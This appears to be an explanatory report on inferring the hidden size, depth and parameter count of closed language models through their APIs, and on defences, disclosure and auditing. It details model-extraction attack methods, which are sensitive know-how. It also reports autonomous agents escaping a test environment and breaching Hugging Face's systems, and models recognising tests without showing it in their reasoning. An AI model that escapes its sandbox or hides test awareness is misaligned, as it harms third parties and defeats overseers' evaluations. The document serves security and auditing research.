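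**Removing logit bias** blocks every method in Carlini and colleagues' paper, but they suggest that other settings, such as temperature and top-k, could also leak logits. Top-p is a simple example. In the four-token model, C has a probability of 0.662. If the customer sets top-p to 0.66, the API always returns C, but at 0.67 it sometimes returns A. The customer can therefore find C's probability by bisection. OpenAI's guide excludes temperature and top-p as well as logit bias for reasoning models, which prevents this.

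**Banned tokens.** Carlini and colleagues write that a block-list would still prevent their attack. This is true only if banning a token doesn't change the log-probabilities shown. Otherwise, a ban works like the bias of −1 in their own attack on restricted APIs, only more strongly. If y is the top token's log-probability before the ban and y′ is its log-probability afterwards, the banned token's probability is

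p = 1 − exp(y − y′)

Banning D in the four-token model raises C's log-probability from −0.412078 to −0.407606. From this increase, a user can correctly calculate that D's original probability was 0.00446. To make a block-list safe, the provider must calculate the displayed log-probabilities before applying the ban, or hide them.

Even without log-probabilities, an unlimited block-list would reveal the ranking of the tokens, because the customer could ban the most likely token, see which comes next, ban that one, and continue through the vocabulary. Finlayson and colleagues found that full rankings are enough to show the hidden size. A limit on the list's length, such as the 300 tokens that OpenAI allowed for biases, would prevent the customer from getting the full ranking this way.

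**Separating biases from log-probabilities.** A provider can stop customers from using logit biases and log-probabilities together. Carlini and colleagues estimate that their attack is ten times cheaper when customers can combine the two. With their best method that needs no log-probabilities, the cost of measuring a hidden size of 4,096 rises from about $21 to $310 at 2024 prices, which might deter a curious customer but not a competitor. OpenAI introduced a similar rule in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with an option that repeated the prompt in the reply.

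Carlini and colleagues simulated a defence that adds noise to the model's outputs. The noise stays the same when a customer repeats a prompt, because the customer could otherwise remove it by averaging. They present the defence as a trade-off, since more noise makes both the extracted matrix and the outputs less accurate.

Adding noise to the logits looks like a poor way to hide the hidden size. Suppose a provider adds independent noise with a typical size of 0.5 to every logit. This changes a token's odds by a factor of about 1.6, enough to spoil many uses of the probabilities. By the formula used earlier for rounding noise, the largest singular value of the noise would be about 194 for 5,000 outputs over 100,000 tokens. A real dimension would stand out from the noise if it changed a typical logit by more than about 0.009, so this noise would hide only very weak dimensions.

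A provider could use a rate limit to cap the number of biased calls a customer makes for each prompt. To measure a hidden size of d, the customer must learn more than d logits per prompt. If the provider allowed 800 calls and each revealed five logits, the customer would learn at most 4,000, enough to measure a hidden size of 2,048 but not 4,096. The provider can't simply set the limit just below its model's hidden size, because customers could then infer that size from the limit. It would also need to combine records from all customers, or one person could get around the limit by using many accounts. Carlini and colleagues consider combining these records a significant privacy risk.

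**Random dimensions.** The provider adds extra columns to W, perpendicular to the existing ones, and appends random numbers to each hidden state. The new columns are small enough to leave predictions almost unchanged but large enough to pass for real dimensions. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small, whose hidden size is 768, appear to have 1,024 dimensions.

The provider could compute the random numbers from the prompt, so that repeated calls gave the same result and a customer couldn't average the numbers away. This is the most attractive defence for a provider that only wants to keep the hidden size secret, since users lose almost nothing. But it doesn't hide the full distribution, and the enlarged subspace would still identify the model.

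### Measuring hidden size from sampled tokens

With NightVision, the method that Ellis and colleagues designed for APIs without logit bias, a customer can measure a token only when the model happens to sample it. The method has four steps:

1. Search for prompts that leave the model very uncertain about the next token. Each prompt consists of five characters from sources such as Arabic, Braille, Chinese, emoji and mathematical symbols. The search changes one character at a time and keeps the changes that make the top token less likely.
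2. Sample each of the best 20,000 prompts up to a million times at a temperature of 2, and record every token's log-probability.
3. Arrange the results in a matrix with one row per prompt and one column per token. Repeatedly delete the row or column with the largest share of missing values until none are missing.
4. Estimate the hidden size from the spectrum of the remaining matrix and round it up to a multiple of 128.

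Prompt choice matters more than temperature. After one unsuitable prompt, the 100 most likely tokens held 95% of the probability at the normal temperature and still held 34% at a temperature of 2. After a suitable prompt, they held 68% and 14%.

Even an ideal prompt requires a huge number of samples, because the final matrix needs more than d tokens that have all appeared for every remaining prompt. Suppose the model gives each of 100,000 tokens the same probability. After N samples, the chance that a particular token has appeared for all of D prompts is about

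(1 − exp(−N/100,000))ᴰ

For a hidden size of 4,096, this chance must be at least about 4.1%. With 5,000 prompts, that takes around 740,000 samples per prompt, or 3.7 billion in total. Real distributions are less even, which raises the number of samples needed, but deleting the hardest prompts and tokens lowers it.

The estimates for 32 open models were off by 23% on average, but the errors varied widely. Twelve estimates, including the four exact ones, were within 10% of the true value. The worst were off by 49–64%, all on models without mixture-of-experts layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method searched only between 1,655 and 3,077, a range that excludes the true value of 4,096.

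The average error also differed by model size, which matters for commercial use. It was about 40% for models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. A customer studying a closed model couldn't check the estimate directly, but could see whether it kept rising with more samples. If it did, it would be safer to treat the estimate as a lower bound.

### What NightVision would cost

Ellis and colleagues say that models with billions of parameters require more than 200 billion tokens. Their full budget, which produced the 23% figure, was about 800 billion tokens, or 20 billion calls of about 40 tokens each. One token in each call is the sampled token.

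APIYI, a reseller, lists OpenAI's Sol at a promotional rate of $4 and $20, compared with $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. The costs below use Sol's rate and assume these are prices per million input and output tokens, as is usual.

| Budget | Calls | Cost | Cost without a system prompt | Time at 1,000 calls a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion tokens | 5 billion | $880,000 | $260,000 | 58 days |
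| 800 billion tokens | 20 billion | $3.5 million | $1 million | 231 days |

The lower costs apply if the customer isn't charged for a system message, which accounts for about 31 of the 40 tokens. The cost would fall further if an API returned many samples for one prompt and charged for the prompt only once, but the sampled tokens alone would still cost $100,000 for the smaller budget.

A large company could afford this, but it would pay a lot for an uncertain estimate of one number. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues measured the exact hidden size of a gpt-3.5-turbo model for $800. The provider could also block NightVision quite easily by limiting how often customers may repeat a prompt, since few of them have a reason to send the same five-character prompt a million times.

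The method can't be used on GPT-6 Astra, because that model returns no log-probabilities and doesn't accept a temperature setting. OpenAI's most capable models provide less than the single log-probability per token that Ellis and colleagues describe as the minimum for modern APIs. Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision only on models they ran themselves, so its accuracy on a commercial service is unknown.

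### Depth and parameter count from response times

The second part of NightVision is much cheaper. It uses only 10 million tokens, or about $40 at Sol's input price. The customer sends prompts of different lengths, asks for one token in reply, and measures how long each reply takes. For long prompts, Ellis and colleagues model the time as

T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

where ℓ is the length of the prompt and L is the number of layers. They estimate the constants α and β from models whose dimensions they know. The ℓ² arises because attention compares each token in the prompt with the others.

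The timings therefore determine only the product Ld, and the customer must divide by an estimate of d to find L. If the estimate of d is 23% too low, the depth comes out 30% too high. The parameter formula given earlier can be written as

P ≈ d(2V + 13Ld)

Since the timings determine Ld, a 23% error in d causes a 23% error in P, even if the timings are perfect.

Timing measurements add their own errors, so estimates for larger models were off by about 50% on average even when they used the true hidden size. Some estimates were much better, such as those for Qwen2.5 7B, which were off by 16% for depth and 14% for parameter count. Smaller models often had errors above 100%, because other overhead made up more of their response time.

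The formula also depends on the architecture. Qwen3.5 models needed a different β because some of their layers use a form of attention whose computation grows linearly with ℓ. When Ellis and colleagues used a calibration from one type of Nvidia GPU on another, the average error stayed at about 50%. But they processed one request at a time, whereas a commercial provider may combine requests, split a model across several GPUs or reuse earlier computations. An outsider would struggle to separate these effects from the effect of depth.

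### Size estimates from text alone

Two other methods estimate a model's total number of parameters without log-probabilities or timings. In one, which Ellis and colleagues describe, Li asks the model about obscure facts. Storing more facts takes more parameters, so Li can estimate the model's size from its share of correct answers, after calibrating the method on open models.

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, instead tests how well a model has memorised 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet* and the US Constitution. Almost every large model has seen these texts in training, so differences in recall should mainly reflect size. The model receives fragments of 4 to 24 tokens and has to supply the next word. Nikolić combines its accuracy on all texts and lengths into a single score, z, and fits the curve

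size in billions of parameters = 41.18 × exp(0.62z)

to 19 open models that don't use mixture-of-experts layers. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two.

For mixture-of-experts models, the method gives only a lower bound. The bound is either half the size predicted by the curve or the size of the largest model, among the 19, that the target clearly outperforms, whichever is larger. It was correct for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models tested, but ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. The bound isn't guaranteed, because in earlier tests about one in ten of the pairwise comparisons used to identify the larger model gave the wrong answer when they gave one.

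The lower bounds for closed models include 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Gemini 3 Flash and 111 billion for GPT-4o. These bounds can't be used to rank models by size. For example, the bound is 217 billion for GPT-5.3 Chat and 111 billion for GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 could still be the larger model.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the bound is 9 billion parameters, slightly above Finlayson and colleagues' guess of 7 billion. The two are compatible if the model is a mixture of experts, because the guess was of the parameters used for each token and the bound is on the total.

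Testing one model takes 123,000 prompts and a few million tokens, which would cost a few tens of dollars at Sol's rate. However, reasoning must be turned off, because a model could otherwise work out the missing word before answering. Nikolić had to exclude Gemini Pro and OpenAI's o-series for this reason, and GPT-6 Astra would be excluded too. A provider could also make a model look smaller by training it not to recite famous texts.

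## Vulnerability or means of accountability

The two groups that extracted output layers in 2024 agree on the mathematics. But Carlini and colleagues present the extraction as an attack on the provider, while Finlayson and colleagues prefer to call it a feature, because customers can use it to check what a provider is serving.

### The disclosure decisions of 2024

Carlini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, treated the method as a security flaw. They tested only models they had advance permission to test, and the only production models among these were five from OpenAI. Before publishing, they informed every provider they knew to be vulnerable, sent advance copies to others that might be, and worked with the affected companies to put mitigations in place. They deleted the data, published the hidden sizes of three older models because OpenAI had since retired them, and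 withheld the sizes of two gpt-3.5-turbo models at OpenAI's request.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the output layer, but argued that the flaw existed whether or not they reported it. Finlayson and colleagues had found it independently, so a malicious person could have too.

Finlayson and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, published their own estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden size. They concluded that the benefits outweighed the harms and that providers did not need to change their APIs. In their view, knowing the hidden size would not help a competitor improve its own model. Full distributions could help someone copy a model or recover its prompts, but these attacks were already known, and the new methods only made them cheaper.

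OpenAI and Google had already restricted their APIs in response to work by Carlini and colleagues. A forum user who posted about the Finlayson paper, *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, expected companies to keep giving up some usefulness in the short term to protect information they considered important.

### What providers could lose

The hidden size is probably the least damaging disclosure. In its GPT-4 report, which Carlini and colleagues quote, OpenAI cites competition and safety as reasons for withholding technical details. But the hidden size is one design choice among many, and people with the same measurement can still disagree about the model. The forum post gave even odds that gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden size was 4,608 and not 4,096, and included a guess that the model had three or four times as many parameters in total as it used for each token. Nobody appears to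 have shown that a competitor gained anything from learning a model's hidden size.

Distillation could harm a provider much more, but log-probabilities seem to be a minor part of the problem. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on maths problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%, and treated this gain as the provider's private skill. They then trained copies of the original model on different kinds of output from the fine-tuned one, and repeated the experiment with a coding skill. The table gives the share of each gain that the copies acquired.

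| Output used for training | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Top log-probabilities | 11.8% | 46.3% |
| All logits | 56.5% | 44.4% |
| Written answers | 96.1% | 100.0% |

The copies in the first two rows learned from the model's predictions on existing text, and those in the last row learned from answers the model had written (2,000 for maths). Hiding an API's log-probabilities would not block this last method, the most effective one, because the API would still return text. Combining logits with written answers raised the maths figure to 102.6%, which is indistinguishable from 100% given the variation between runs.

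These models had only 0.6 billion parameters, and each copy started from the same base model as its target, which a competitor usually couldn't arrange. But there is similar evidence from commercial models. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models, without using any log-probabilities, on the reasoning summaries that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini return. After reinforcement learning, these models performed about as well as models trained on the full reasoning.

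Exposed prompts mostly harm businesses that build products on someone else's model. A business may have spent months refining its system message and regard it as a trade secret. Log-probabilities increase the risk, but inverters have so far recovered system messages poorly, and some need only the text of the replies.

Users may also have a legitimate interest in these instructions. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists the system prompts in force among the records held by the company that deploys a model. A regulator investigating an incident typically sees only inputs and outputs and depends on that company for the rest.

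Tracking log-probabilities can reveal that a prompt has changed without revealing its contents, which would partly protect both interests. But it works only where users can get log-probabilities. Monitoring xAI's developer API would not necessarily have caught a change made only on X.

### What customers and others could gain

The best evidence of a benefit concerns companies that host open models. Chauvin and colleagues tracked log-probabilities, and nearly all the suspected changes they found affected models with public weights. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which they tracked for a combined 6.9 years. When they asked some of the providers about earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

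Hosts of open models have a weak case for withholding log-probabilities. Anyone can download an open model and read its hidden size and output matrix, so returning log-probabilities reveals nothing new about its architecture. A host might still want to hide its own fine-tuning or cost-saving measures, but a customer would want to detect those.

*KBF* (2026) points out that resellers of closed models have a similar incentive to cheat, since they can profit by silently replacing a flagship model with a cheaper one. It proposes a test that sends questions at the edge of the model's knowledge to both the reseller and the official API, then compares the text they return. *API-TAIL* also needs only text. Customers can therefore detect some substitutions without log-probabilities, but text-based tests generally need far more output, and legitimate differences in settings can make the same model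 look like a different one.

Tracking log-probabilities doesn't guarantee detection either. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could recognise the monitoring prompt and always return the same stored values, although getting caught would damage its reputation. A provider can also make tracking more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter; the researchers had been requesting one.

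Other outsiders use log-probabilities for purposes unrelated to substitution:

- **Training data.** *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses token probabilities to look for evidence that a model was trained on particular documents. Some of its measures require the full distribution. Authors whose work was used without permission could benefit.
- **Research on closed models.** Liao and colleagues wanted to measure how much irrelevant context influences an AI agent's choice of action. Closed APIs did not provide the scores their main test needed, so they used a weaker test with yes-or-no questions on two older GPT models.
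- **Non-specialist auditors.** *LLM-FACETS* (2026) colours each word of a reply by its probability, so that people without technical training can see where a model is guessing.

The evidence for attribution and licence enforcement is weaker. Researchers have shown that both geometric signatures distinguish open models, but there is no published case in which either settled a dispute. Someone harmed by a chatbot's reply would normally have only the text, not the log-probabilities needed to check where it came from.

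Licence enforcement would mainly benefit developers of open models. A more basic weakness is that a company that breaks a licence could evade the test by fine-tuning the model slightly or by no longer returning log-probabilities. As long as companies can choose whether to provide this access, the test works best against those that are careless or don't expect anyone to check.

### Disputed facts and competing interests

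Experiments could settle part of the disagreement. Researchers could train clones with and without a stolen output layer to find out whether it makes larger attacks easier. They could also repeat the distillation experiments with larger models that don't share a base. Continued tracking would help show how often closed models change without notice.

Even full answers would not show how much verification would justify the loss of a trade secret, because the provider loses confidentiality while the benefits go to customers, researchers and sometimes members of the public who have no contract with the provider. Chauvin and colleagues think companies should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, including hardware changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats many details relevant to safety and security as legitimately confidential, and argues that outside experts should verify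 companies' claims using secure access to non-public information.

The evidence favours different rules for different providers. Hosts of unmodified open models have little reason to withhold log-probabilities. For closed models, revealing the hidden size does little known harm, but there is also little evidence that providers silently change them, and whether to reveal log-probabilities depends more on whose interests come first.

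### Access for accredited auditors

A provider could hide log-probabilities from the public but give them to approved auditors. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies this as "grey-box" access, which falls between seeing only a model's replies and having full access to its internals. The paper acknowledges, citing the 2024 attack, that an auditor could use log-probabilities to work out the model's hidden size, and suggests controlling this risk with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and access limited to what the auditor needs.

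One benefit is more precise measurement. Suppose a model chooses a dangerous option with a probability of 0.1%. An auditor who draws 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of never seeing it. If the choice depends on a single token, the auditor can read the risk directly from that token's log-probability.

According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, with some exceptions. They must also give these evaluators adequate access, for example to logits, activations and chains of thought. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define "appropriate" access. They match grey-box access to the code's middle standard, "the state of the art", and think access to replies alone could meet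 the lowest, "best practice".

Log-probabilities would help some audits more than others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit with different amounts of access, data and computing power. For estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently, more data and computing power helped more than deeper access. Access was decisive for detecting a developer who reports the response to a different input, and access to the layers closest to the input helped most.

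In the third audit, auditors tried to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Only the first hidden layer they gained access to was crucial. They started at the output and worked inwards, so this appears to be the model's last layer. Its state can be recovered, up to an unknown matrix, from enough log-probabilities. An auditor with thousands of log-probabilities per reply might therefore do nearly as well as one with access to that layer, but 20 would not be enough.

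Some evaluators also want access to models' internals. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outsiders need it because models can recognise that someone is testing them, sometimes without mentioning it in their visible reasoning.

If only auditors could see log-probabilities, customers would also lose an inexpensive way to monitor an API. An auditor who examines a model before release can't tell whether the API still serves the same model six months later.

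### Evaluators inside companies

Another option is for independent evaluators to work inside the company, which could then show them log-probabilities and much else without making that information public. Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access.

A recent investigation at OpenAI shows how a company can limit even evaluators working on its premises. Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation was done by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved for new outputs. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their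 report.

In other cases, OpenAI has given outside testers more access. *Strengthening safety with external testing* mentions early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, for some organisations, direct access to chains of thought. But OpenAI still decides who gets what access. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them could train its model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) therefore argues that any arrangement must protect both the model and the tests, and considers using cryptography and secure hardware to do so.

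### Signatures and proofs from the provider

A provider could publish its model's output subspace as a signature so that customers would not have to pay to extract it. But this would give away the hidden size and the output matrix up to an unknown factor, the same information that Carlini and colleagues call stolen. Anyone could also use the published subspace to forge outputs. Giving the ellipsoid to a trusted third party, as Finlayson and colleagues proposed in 2025, makes forgery much harder, but then only that party can check outputs. Both schemes still require the API to return thousands of log-probabilities for each output checked.

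Cryptographic proofs avoid this requirement. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model, a short code that identifies the weights without revealing them. With each reply, it sends a commitment to the logits, which prevents it from changing them later. Randomly chosen requests are then audited using verifiable computation, a way to prove that a calculation was done correctly. The necessary data takes up about 1 kilobyte per token, even for the largest open models.

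Checking only a sample of requests matters because each proof takes a lot of computation. Chauvin and colleagues cite an earlier system that took several minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. If a provider sent 10% of requests to a cheaper model and checking a substituted request always revealed the substitution, 44 random checks would have a 99% chance of catching at least one.

The provider has to build and run such a system, so it would help most where customers or regulators could require one. A hash shows only which model ran, not whether it is safe. But an evaluator could record the hash of the model it tested, and customers could then check, without seeing the model's weights or log-probabilities, that the API was still serving it.
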